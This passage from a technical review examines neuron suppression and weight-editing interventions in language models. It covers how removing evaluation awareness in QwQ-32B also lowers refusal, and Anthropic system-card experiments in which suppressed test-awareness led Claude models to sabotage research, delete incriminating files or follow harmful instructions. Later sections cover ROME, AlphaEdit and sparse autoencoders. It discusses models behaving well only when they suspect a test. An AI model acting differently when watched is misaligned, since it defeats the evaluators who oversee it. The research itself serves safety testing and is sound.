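Refusal fell substantially without any loss of text about tests, so at least one of the other routes must contribute. The evidence is weak at 5,000 neurons, where suppressing random neurons produced more than half of the effect, but strong at 10,000 or more.

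The results for 1,000 neurons suggest that fixing few enough neurons might avoid most of the side effect. On another benchmark, whose prompts contain several cues that they are tests, fixing 1,000 neurons lowered the rate at which the model recognised safety tests from 18.7 to 2.7 per cent. Fixing 30,000 lowered it only slightly further, to 0.3 per cent. That experiment had no random control, but it suggests that most of the intended effect comes from neurons whose suppression hardly changes refusal.

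### Keeping the refusal component

The researchers then tested the direct route by changing what the intervention removes. Fixing a set $S$ of neurons in one layer changes the MLP block's output by

$$\Delta = \sum_{j \in S} (m_j - a_j)\, v_j$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's normal activation, $m_j$ is the fixed value and $v_j$ is its write vector. If $\hat{r}$ is a vector of length 1 in the refusal direction for that layer, the modified intervention applies this change instead:

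$$\Delta' = \Delta - (\hat{r} \cdot \Delta)\, \hat{r}$$

The subtraction keeps only the part of the change at right angles to $\hat{r}$. If the original change is 3 units along the refusal direction and 4 units at right angles to it, only the 4 units remain. The block therefore writes exactly as much along the refusal direction as it would have without the intervention. This is the experimental counterpart of the earlier write-vector example, in which mean replacement left the grammar part unchanged.

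On SorryBench, QwQ-32B refused 59.7 per cent of requests when intact, 54.0 per cent with 10,000 neurons fixed, and 57.3 per cent when the intervention kept the refusal component. Keeping that component restored 3.3 of the 5.7 percentage points lost. On AgentHarm, it also restored part of the lost refusal, and the model remarked on tests about as rarely as under the plain intervention.

In one AgentHarm task, which asked for hateful posts about refugees, the intact model treated the request as a possible test and refused. With 30,000 neurons fixed, it published the posts in the benchmark's simulated environment. With the refusal component kept, it refused again, citing guidelines without mentioning a test.

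Feng and colleagues used the same three conditions to divide the fall in refusal between the routes. They attributed the part of the fall that the projection reversed to the neurons' write to the refusal direction. They split the rest according to whether the intact model had mentioned a test in that run. The table gives each share as a percentage of the fall, with its 95 per cent interval in brackets.

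| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusal (points) | Missing text | Silent awareness and other internal changes | Write to the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 10 (−9 to 31) | 39 (−7 to 87) | 51 (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 4 (−6 to 12) | 39 (16 to 62) | 57 (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 | 5 (−2 to 11) | 47 (32 to 63) | 48 (31 to 64) |

At 5,000 neurons, the number in the headline result, the direct write could account for anywhere from almost none to almost all of the fall. Results from suppressing more neurons support the claim that it accounts for about half.

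Missing text may account for a small share of the change in refusal mainly because QwQ-32B remarked on a test in only 108 of the 1,320 SorryBench runs (8 per cent). Missing text could matter much more in a model that makes such remarks in half of its responses. The researchers also let QwQ-32B write its first remark about a test and fixed the neurons only afterwards. Refusal then fell by at most 2.2 points, but the model already refused about 95 per cent of these requests, so we can conclude little from this result.

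The middle share is an upper bound on silent awareness because it also includes any general disturbance. At 10,000 neurons, the share is about 2.2 points of refusal, and fixing random neurons lowered refusal by 1.4 points in runs without remarks. At 20,000, the share is 4.4 points, but fixing random neurons did not lower refusal, so general disturbance is a poor explanation there.

### What the projection may miss

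The projection preserves one direction in each layer, and refusal may depend on others. It also protects only what the block itself writes, so later layers still receive a changed residual stream and may write less along the refusal direction in response. Both limitations would make the estimated direct share too low.

It could also be too high. The researchers estimated the refusal direction by comparing prompts the model usually refuses with prompts it usually answers, all taken from safety benchmarks, including SorryBench. The prompts a model refuses most reliably may also be the ones that look most like tests. If so, the refusal direction would include some evaluation awareness, and preserving it would restore some of the awareness the intervention was supposed to remove. The continued absence of remarks doesn't rule this out, because the model could be aware of the evaluation without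 mentioning it. Measuring this unspoken awareness with the refusal component kept would be a useful check.

Few of the selected neurons are closely aligned with refusal. Feng and colleagues counted a write vector as strongly aligned if it was among the 0.1 per cent in its layer closest to the refusal direction or its opposite. About 29 of the 5,000 top-ranked neurons (0.58 per cent) met this standard, compared with 0.09 per cent of random neurons. The top 30,000 included 111 such neurons. Leaving them out of the set would show whether they account for the direct effect. Better selection could avoid much of the side effect without a projection if they do, but not if the effect comes from many weakly aligned neurons combined.

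### Why the lower refusal rate is not an estimate of behaviour in use

With 10,000 neurons fixed, QwQ-32B refuses 54.0 per cent of these requests, a drop of 5.7 points. If the decomposition is right, evaluation awareness accounts for at most 2.4 of those points. The rest is damage to refusal itself, which would lower the rate just as much if the altered model were answering a real user. A tester who reported 54.0 per cent as the rate in deployment would then be underestimating how often the unaltered model refuses when it does not suspect a test.

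The rate of 57.3 per cent with the refusal component kept is a better estimate, but it still includes any general disturbance from the intervention. The model may also remain silently aware that it is being tested. The researchers measured this silent awareness with a linear probe, a direction in the residual stream that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. It did so fairly well on new examples, with an AUROC of 0.814. Fixing the values of 30,000 neurons lowered the average score on SorryBench prompts by 1.98, but fixing random neurons lowered it by 1.07, so more than half of the fall may not be specific to awareness. It is also unclear from the scores how much awareness remains.

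A tester could report the intact model's refusal rate alongside the rates under both versions of the intervention, with random controls for each version. If all the rates were similar, awareness of being tested would probably matter little. A large fall would be hard to interpret, because the model might be faking good behaviour in tests, or the intervention might have weakened refusal.

### Steering shifts refusal too

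Most earlier experiments of this kind used steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the residual stream instead of changing particular neurons. Feng and colleagues compared the two methods in QwQ-32B by steering away from an evaluation-awareness direction in six layers. The table gives percentages of responses. (The SorryBench baseline differs slightly from the one above.)

| Test | Intervention | Refuses | Remarks on a test |
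|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | None | 31.0 | 14.0 |
| AgentHarm | Steering | 23.1 | 11.0 |
| AgentHarm | 10,000 neurons fixed | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| SorryBench | None | 59.4 | 9.2 |
| SorryBench | Steering | 51.7 | 3.5 |
| SorryBench | 20,000 neurons fixed | 50.4 | 0.0 |

On AgentHarm, steering lowered refusal by 7.9 points but removed only about a fifth of the remarks, a reduction that could be due to chance (p = 0.073). Reduced awareness probably doesn't explain the whole effect on refusal, because awareness appears to have barely changed. The neuron intervention affected refusal about as much but removed nearly all the remarks, so it was more precise by this measure.

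Interventions that don't target evaluation awareness can also change refusal. Feng and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that steering vectors for various traits change how easily a model can be manipulated into harmful answers, because the vectors overlap with the refusal direction. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, scaling neurons chosen for predicting false answers also changed how often models helped with harmful requests. A researcher who intervenes on one safety behaviour should probably expect some change in refusal unless measurements show otherwise.

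### What Anthropic's system cards report

Commercial developers can run such experiments on models whose internals outsiders cannot access. Anthropic has published several in the system cards for its Claude models. These experiments suppress directions rather than individual neurons, so they show whether the side effect appears in larger systems but not which neurons cause it.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers suppressed 14 directions that they suspected of supporting evaluation awareness. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in activation between pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. The researchers tested the model on 100 invented situations in which it had a motive and an opportunity to misbehave.

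The intact model commented on being tested more than 80 per cent of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made these comments significantly rarer. Suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, mostly in 5 per cent of cases or fewer and at most in 8 to 9 per cent. Ten random features reduced the comments less and produced no misconduct. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of these situations without steering.

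The effect varied between tests. Misconduct rose from zero to a few per cent in situations designed to elicit research sabotage, but stayed at zero in a test about financial crimes. In simulated conversations, the increase in bad behaviour came mostly from the model following harmful instructions, rather than pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

The random features are a good control for general disturbance, but Anthropic matched their strength to that of the ten autoencoder features, not the four directions from prompt pairs. Random features are also unlikely to overlap with ethical behaviour, so they cannot be used to test whether the chosen directions do. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions might combine awareness with alignment, but considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features seem to refer to good or bad behaviour.

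The results from QwQ-32B make that argument less reassuring. The sentences that Feng and colleagues used to find their neurons rarely mentioned refusal either, yet the neurons' write vectors had a refusal component. Repeating Anthropic's experiment while keeping a refusal component would be more informative than inspecting the labels.

Strong steering can also damage reasoning. The researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error and excluded responses a classifier marked as garbled. In one case, the steered model deleted incriminating files without its usual deliberation, and Anthropic suggests the steering may have degraded its reasoning.

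Anthropic's later results are similar. Passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* report modest increases in that model's cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, and limited effects on other evaluations. For Claude Mythos Preview, hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness* describes more cooperation with misuse but little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Misconduct remained lower than in earlier models without steering. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more remarks about tests than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour so far.

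In these models, suppression mainly made the model more likely to comply with other people's harmful requests. This would be expected if the directions overlap with refusal, but it also fits another explanation in the Opus 4.6 card, that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. A suspicious request can look like a test and like attempted misuse for much the same reasons. Suppressing the suspicion would then remove a safeguard that also works with real users, and the fall in refusal would again overstate how much worse the model behaves in deployment. thezvi remarks that this should not be very hard to test.

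### Adding refusal by zeroing weights

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, offer some evidence that refusal can be changed precisely on purpose, even though it is easy to disturb by accident. They made models refuse more by setting selected rows of the models' weight matrices to zero. Each row produces one output of its matrix. They considered rows in both attention and MLP blocks, 1.38 million in Llama 3.1 8B. With one of their ranking methods, 78 per cent of the top-ranked rows fed MLP neurons. Zeroing such a row silences its neuron, so most of that intervention resembles ordinary neuron ablation.

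They selected rows that they estimated favour the opening words of a compliant answer over those of a refusal, and do so more for harmful requests than for matching harmless ones. They also penalised rows that matter for predicting ordinary text. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the selected rows raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime to between 82 and 95 per cent, with hate starting at 48.8 per cent. Refusal of the matching harmless requests stayed at 8 per cent or less, and perplexity rose by 2 to 4 points.

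The claim that this preserves fluency is therefore roughly correct, as measured by perplexity. But the intervention had serious side effects elsewhere. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent. The edited models evidently refuse requests much more often because of a superficial resemblance to harmful ones, and the matched harmless requests were too easy to reveal this.

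The procedure also partly explains the low figure for those matched requests. Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings and, among those that kept refusal of harmless requests at or below 10 per cent, chose the one that produced the most refusal of harmful requests. Their perplexity limit of 100 was very loose.

The edit worked far less well for medical and legal requests, where the researchers had to zero 5 to 10 per cent of the rows to produce many refusals. At the high end of that range, accuracy on GSM8K fell to about zero and the score on a broad knowledge test fell by about 45 points.

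As a control, they zeroed random rows, matching the selected set's count in each layer. For hate, refusal averaged 27.4 per cent across three random sets, compared with 81.4 per cent for the selected rows. The choice of rows clearly mattered, but the comparison may exaggerate how specific the selected rows are to refusal. The selection method penalised rows that ordinary language depends on, while the random sets were drawn without that penalty. In a smaller Llama model, zeroing a random 5 per cent of rows raised perplexity from 16.5 to 993 or more. A fairer control would apply the same penalty when choosing random rows.

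All three random sets also lowered refusal of hateful requests, which suggests that general damage can lower refusal. Garbled answers may explain part of this, since a refusal classifier would probably not count them as refusals. One of the simpler ranking methods also lowered refusal in every category, although the researchers were trying to raise it. It apparently picked very active rows, some of which supported refusal. By contrast, replacing 30,000 random neurons with their average values lowered QwQ-32B's refusal by only 2 points. The models and the number of units differ, but zeroing may well explain part of the larger drop.

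Different kinds of refusal share some rows. In Qwen3-8B, the sets of rows chosen for hate and crime had an overlap of 0.445, and those for medical and legal requests had an overlap of 0.287. The overlap between either of the first two sets and either of the last two was at most 0.13. An intervention that changes refusal of hateful requests is therefore likely to change refusal of crime-related requests too, though Eswar and colleagues have not tested this directly.

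For a single category, two ranking methods chose top-ranked sets that overlapped by only 3 to 6 per cent, and zeroing either set could raise refusal. Many different sets of units can evidently change this behaviour, so a researcher suppressing neurons for another purpose can't protect refusal just by avoiding a published list of refusal neurons.

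## Permanent edits to weights

A permanent edit changes the model's weights, unlike suppression at run time. Researchers usually make such edits to replace one fact with another, which they call model editing. The aim is to change one answer and nothing else, so side effects matter as much as they do in suppression. Some of the most severe side effects came from a mistake in one method's code, and others from the combined effect of thousands of small edits. The experiments below used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

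### Finding the neurons behind a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raise each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value $\bar a_i$ and add up the effect on the probability $P$ of the right answer:

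$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = \bar a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\alpha$$

For a single neuron, this integral equals $P(\bar a_i) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability would fall if the researchers zeroed that neuron alone.

A neuron might score highly because it handles the prompt's grammar. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used about nine wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of them. This left about four neurons per fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, and two facts of different kinds shared 0.09. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, so the model evidently doesn't depend only on those neurons.

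To replace a fact, the researchers changed the write vectors of its neurons by subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

They also tried to erase whole relations, such as people's places of birth, by setting the write vectors of 20 neurons to zero. The table gives perplexity before and after.

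| Erased relation | Prompts about that relation | Prompts about other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Place of work | 58.0 → 140.0 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The edits only partly erased the target relation, as the right answers typically kept between 41 and 73 per cent of their former probability. The side effects were small by comparison, with the average loss on other relations rising at most 13 per cent as much as the loss on the target relation. But this average can hide serious damage to a few relations, and prompts about facts don't test whether grammar suffered.

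### The same search finds neurons for agreement

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied this search to grammar. They used 1,000 minimal pairs from BLiMP in which a determiner has to match a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses" against "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, one neuron appeared in the results for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Another appeared for 93 per cent of combinations with "this" and 75 per cent of those with "that".

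Zeroing the plural neuron's activation made plural determiners less likely and most singular ones more likely. The effect extended to words the researchers hadn't used in the search, such as "several", "both" and "every". It also made "scattered" less likely. That word comes before plural nouns more often, but it doesn't mark number, and "scattered rioting" is grammatical. "Any", "all" and "unified" shifted too, by smaller amounts. Tests using minimal pairs wouldn't detect this side effect, because using "scattered" less often isn't a grammatical error.

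The shifts in probability rarely changed which word the model preferred. Accuracy fell by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points on four sets of determiner pairs.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge of facts or grammar. They argue that the rest of the model must determine the final prediction, because zeroing the neurons so rarely changes it. This is weak evidence, since other neurons may carry the same information or later layers may compensate. Their point about the word "scattered" is stronger. A neuron that encoded only the agreement rule would not affect a word to which the rule doesn't apply, so this neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together.

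The result also casts doubt on the filter that Dai and colleagues used. Varying the wording of the prompts removes neurons specific to one phrasing, but all the prompts for a relation may still require the same kind of word as an answer. A neuron that promotes that kind of word would then be mistaken for one specific to the fact, and editing it could change unrelated text. The experiments don't show how often this happens.

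### Rank-one editing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes a whole weight matrix instead of a few neurons. To decide where to edit, they added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", and then restored the model's internal states one at a time. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. They therefore chose to edit an MLP block in the middle layers.

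ROME treats the block's last weight matrix $W$ as a lookup table. The columns of $W$ are the neurons' write vectors. The key $k$ is the list of the neurons' activations at a token, and the value is the block's output, $Wk$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method has three steps:

1. Run the subject through the model after 50 random snippets of text, and average the activations at its last token. This gives the key $k_*$.
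2. Search for an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the block's normal output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ gives $v_*$ and other keys give nearly the same values as before.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

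Here $C$ records how strongly the neurons are active, separately and together, in Wikipedia text. Every write vector in the block changes by some multiple of the same vector, $v_* - Wk_*$, which is what "rank-one" means. For any other key $k$, the output changes by that vector times

$$\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

so the edit disturbs other text to the extent that its key overlaps with the subject's.

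Suppose a block has two neurons, the subject's key is (3, 4), and ordinary text uses the first neuron much more than the second, with average squared activations of 9 and 1. If the formula ignored $C$, a text with the key (5, 0) would receive 15/25, or 60 per cent, of the change intended for the subject. Including $C$ reduces this to about 10 per cent, but raises the share for a text with the key (0, 5) from 80 to 118 per cent. ROME thus protects ordinary text by concentrating the disturbance on neurons that ordinary text seldom uses.

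Niu and colleagues tested ROME on three relations in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Between 96 and 100 per cent of edits succeeded on the targeted prompt, but far fewer carried over to reversed sentences or synonyms. After an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still gave Italy as the country whose capital is Rome. Another edit changed the professional it gave for a toothache to a lawyer, but it still gave a dentist for "tooth pain". An edit that put "is" after "the authors" did not change the "are" after "the pilots".

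Niu and colleagues see these failures as further evidence that the edited weights don't store knowledge. But the formula predicts at least some of them, because a sentence about Rome has a different key from one about Canada, and ROME is designed to affect other keys as little as possible. This narrowness prevents an edit from changing a fact consistently, but it also limits the edit's side effects.

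### Collapse after a single edit

Most single edits with ROME do little general harm. None of 1,000 randomly chosen single edits to Llama 2 7B raised perplexity above 36.7, from 33.2 in the intact model. But Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a few edits each destroyed the model. They tested four methods on three models with two sets of edits, and looked for edits that raised perplexity above 1,000. ROME produced 77 such cases in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B, all on CounterFact, a set of about 22,000 false statements. In GPT-J's worst case, accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61 per cent to zero.

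The standard check for side effects, testing whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same, can miss such a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL replaced Apple with Microsoft as the maker of a product called Motion. The edit raised perplexity to 6,275, but the model still passed the check. After another edit, the model failed the check even though perplexity stayed at its normal 68.4.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) traced the collapse to the denominator in ROME's update formula. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.6 in normal edits and 0.04 in edits that caused collapse, which made the updates hundreds of times too large. ROME's released code computed some keys from the subject preceded by random text and others from the subject alone. This inconsistency was mostly harmless unless the subject was the first token, as in "Canada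 is a part of". In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, activations at the first token are so unusual that the two kinds of key hardly overlap.

Llama 2 does not have this problem because a special token is placed before the text. Its 21 collapses involved subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Clint Murchison, Jr.", and Yang and colleagues do not explain them. Massive activations might be the cause, since in this model they also occur at the first full stop. If so, preceding the subject with random text that already contains a full stop would give the subject a very different key.

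The correction uses the keys with random text throughout. The table shows its effect on the edits that had caused each model to collapse, including the percentage that succeeded.

| Model | Perplexity, intact | Highest with original ROME | Highest with consistent keys | Success, plain prompt | Success, text before the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 | 5 | 100 |
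| GPT-J | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 | 31 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 | 19 | 91 |

The correction prevents the collapse, but most of these edits then fail on a plain prompt, because the subject alone still produces the unusual key. They work if the user puts random text first. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) independently found the same inconsistency. The collapses therefore came mainly from the method, so they are not evidence that the weights storing a single fact also support all of the model's language ability.

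### Wear from many edits

Edits that don't cause a collapse individually can still damage a model as they accumulate. Yang and colleagues made 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2 7B in succession. With ROME, perplexity rose only from 37.3 to 37.5. With MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads edits over several layers, it rose to 99.8, and accuracy on open factual questions fell from 18.6 to 1.2 per cent. When they used 107 edits that had each caused a collapse individually, the model collapsed within 60 edits for nearly every combination of method and model. *Rebuilding ROME* corrects ROME so that it can make successive edits, but performance still declines as the number of edits grows.

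*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared several methods over 2,000 successive edits. In Llama 3 8B, ROME and MEMIT brought scores on six general language tests close to zero. On prompts about similar subjects that the edits should not have affected, the model originally gave the right answer a higher probability than the false one 89 per cent of the time. This fell to 49 per cent with ROME and 52 per cent with MEMIT, about the same as guessing. With both methods, the new answer was still more likely than the old one for only about 65 per cent of the edits. In GPT-J, this last figure was 99 per cent with MEMIT, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

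### Edits in directions that other text does not use

AlphaEdit, the method that Fang and colleagues propose, restricts each update to combinations of activations that other text hardly produces. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$ and find the directions that these keys leave unused, called the null space. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, an update of the form $\Delta P$ satisfies

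$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$$

so the block's output for all 100,000 facts stays the same, however large $\Delta$ is. A further term discourages the update from disturbing earlier edits.

Suppose a block has three neurons and the preserved facts activate only the first two. AlphaEdit can then change only the third neuron's write vector. If the new subject's key is (3, 0, 4), changing the output by $\delta$ requires adding $\delta/4$ to that vector. If the key is (3, 0, 0.1), the same change requires adding $10\delta$, and the output then changes by ten times the intended amount on any other text that gives the third neuron an activation of 1. AlphaEdit penalises such large updates, so in practice the edit would probably fail instead.

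The guarantee therefore covers only the sampled keys, and the number of unused directions is limited. It is also approximate in practice, because the researchers count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the keys use it, is at most 0.01, rather than requiring it to be zero.

After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99 per cent of cases, and it kept its general ability even after 3,000 edits. But the share of cases in which it favoured the right answer on similar subjects fell from 89 to 68 per cent, so the protection did not cover many closely related facts.

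*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, June 2026) reproduced these figures and continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model preferred the new answer for an edited fact, and the percentage on which it preferred the right answer for a similar subject. A model that ignored the prompt would score about 50 on both.

| Model | Prompts | Intact | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
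|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Edited facts | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Similar subjects | 89.5 | 69.0 | 49.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-J | Edited facts | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-J | Similar subjects | 83.4 | 75.7 | 51.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | Edited facts | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Similar subjects | 78.1 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited facts | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
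| Llama 3.2 3B | Similar subjects | 87.1 | 66.5 | 46.7 | 44.9 |

All four models seem to have collapsed by 5,000 edits, perhaps because the unused directions had run out. But GPT-J had almost fully recovered by 10,000, and 5,000 more edits should not repair a model. Its scores on general language tests also declined only gradually. Suresh and Hariharan say that the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation, and if so, the collapse could be one too.

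The evidence of lasting damage is clearer in Llama 3 8B. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which tests refusal with a mix of unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe, held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. The combined score doesn't show whether the model refused too little, refused too much or stopped making sense.

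Edited models also wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, although the probability-based measures matched the original paper's results. Part of the cause was probably a fault in the code that generates text. Replacing that code largely fixed the text from unedited models but not from edited ones, so the edits may have damaged fluency in a way that comparing the probabilities of two answers can't detect.

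The method doesn't transfer to every architecture. It worked well in Qwen2.5-3B, where preference for the right answer on similar subjects fell only from 84 to 80 per cent. In Gemma 2 2B, fewer than half of the edits succeeded, possibly because this model normalises the MLP block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The method also failed in Phi-3, but even the intact model barely distinguished "Paris" from "Berlin" as an answer, which suggests a problem with the test.

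### Compared with suppression at run time

A researcher can reverse an edit exactly by subtracting the update, but needs a record of the update or a copy of the original weights. Someone who downloads an edited model usually has neither. But ROME edits leave traces. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the rank-one form of the update can help identify the edited layer, and how the altered matrix can help identify the edited relation.

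Zeroing a neuron can remove only that neuron's output, and zeroing it again changes nothing. The size of a weight edit has no such limit, so a denominator close to zero in the edit's formula could destroy a model. Each new edit also acts on weights that earlier edits have changed, so a model that passes its tests after 2,000 edits may fail them after 5,000.

However, an edit can be more selective than suppression. Zeroing a neuron affects all text in which the neuron is active, whereas a ROME edit responds to a particular pattern of activations across the whole block. It can therefore change the answer for one subject while preserving most of what the same neurons contribute to other text.

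Editing a model's weights gives weaker evidence than suppression about what the original weights did. If zeroing a neuron damages an ability, and the usual controls are in place, the intact model probably relied on that neuron. A successful edit doesn't show the same, because a strong enough new output can override information stored elsewhere. Niu and colleagues note that Hase and colleagues had found discrepancies between causal tracing results and the effects of editing with ROME.

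Successive edits measure how much the weights can change without affecting how the model handles ordinary text. Several models can evidently take 2,000 or 3,000 replaced facts. Removing a behaviour such as toxic text could require much larger changes, since it can follow from a huge variety of contexts, each with its own key. Fang and colleagues suggest that null-space projection could also improve safety without harming other abilities, but they have not tested this.

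## Whether smaller or better-chosen units reduce the side effects

Suppressing units that match a behaviour better than individual neurons do usually spares more of what the researcher wants to keep. Some side effects remain, so a poor choice of unit is not their only cause. The way a researcher suppresses a unit can matter as much as which unit they choose. The detailed results below come from open-weight models with at most 12 billion parameters.

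### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The main alternative to the neuron is a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. It rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$h = b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i + \varepsilon(h)$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is how active that feature is, and $\varepsilon(h)$ is the part of $h$ that the SAE does not reproduce. Training favours a small $\varepsilon$ and few active features. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B has about 65,000 features for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions, and about 93 of them are active at a time. To suppress a feature, a researcher lowers $f_i$ and passes the result to the rest of the model.

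In principle, suppressing SAE features avoids a problem with removing directions. In the earlier example of three features on two neurons, removing the direction of feature 2 also removed a quarter of the squared length of each other feature, even when feature 2 was absent. Suppose an SAE has learned all three features. When only feature 3 is active, the reading for feature 2 is −0.5, which the SAE treats as zero, so suppressing feature 2 changes nothing. When features 2 and 3 are both active, each reads as 0.5. Subtracting feature 2's share then lowers its reading to zero and raises feature 3's to 0.75, closer to its true value of 1.

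This only works if the SAE finds the features the model uses, and real SAE features still overlap. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, listed the 80 most active units for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Gemma-2-2B. About 38 per cent of the residual-stream dimensions on these lists were on all four, compared with 18 per cent of the features from an SAE with about 16,000 features. A larger SAE had less overlap. Some of the shared features may respond to something all the examples have in common, such as the prompt format, so the remaining overlap isn't necessarily entanglement.

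### Suppressing part of a unit's range

A unit that responds to two concepts may respond more strongly to one, and a researcher can use this difference to target one concept without choosing a different unit. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, measure a unit's average activation $\mu$ and its standard deviation $\sigma$ on examples of the target concept, then zero the unit only when its activation is between $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ and $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. If the activations follow a bell curve, this range covers about 98.8 per cent of the target examples. Their units are dimensions of the residual stream near the end of the model, not MLP neurons.

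How much this helps depends on how much the unit's activation differs between the target concept and other text. Suppose its activation averages 8 on the target concept with a standard deviation of 1, so the range is 5.5 to 10.5. If it averages 4 on other text with the same standard deviation, about 7 per cent of that text falls within the range. If it averages 6, about 69 per cent does, and the method is not much better than zeroing the unit everywhere.

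The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers removed one category from a classification task. AG News has four news topics and DBpedia has 14 types of encyclopaedia article. The researchers suppressed half of the units in GPT-2 and 30 per cent in Llama.

| Model | Test | Zeroing: target | Zeroing: other categories | Range only: target | Range only: other categories |
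|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | AG News | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 73.5 | 10.3 | 73.7 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 | DBpedia | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AG News | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Emotions | 79.5 | 69.6 | 79.7 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DBpedia | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Limiting the range removed nearly as much of the target and did less damage to everything else. Most of the side effect disappeared in GPT-2, which the researchers had fine-tuned for each test. In Llama, which they hadn't fine-tuned, accuracy on the other categories still fell by 48 to 66 points, so even with the largest improvement, about 25 points on DBpedia, the model was nearly useless for the task.

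Haider and colleagues say their method preserves other concepts better in all settings, but their figures include exceptions. When they removed one of the four news topics from GPT-2, accuracy on the others fell by 8.0 points with their limited-range method and by 2.4 points with ordinary zeroing.

### Weighting by the probability of the concept

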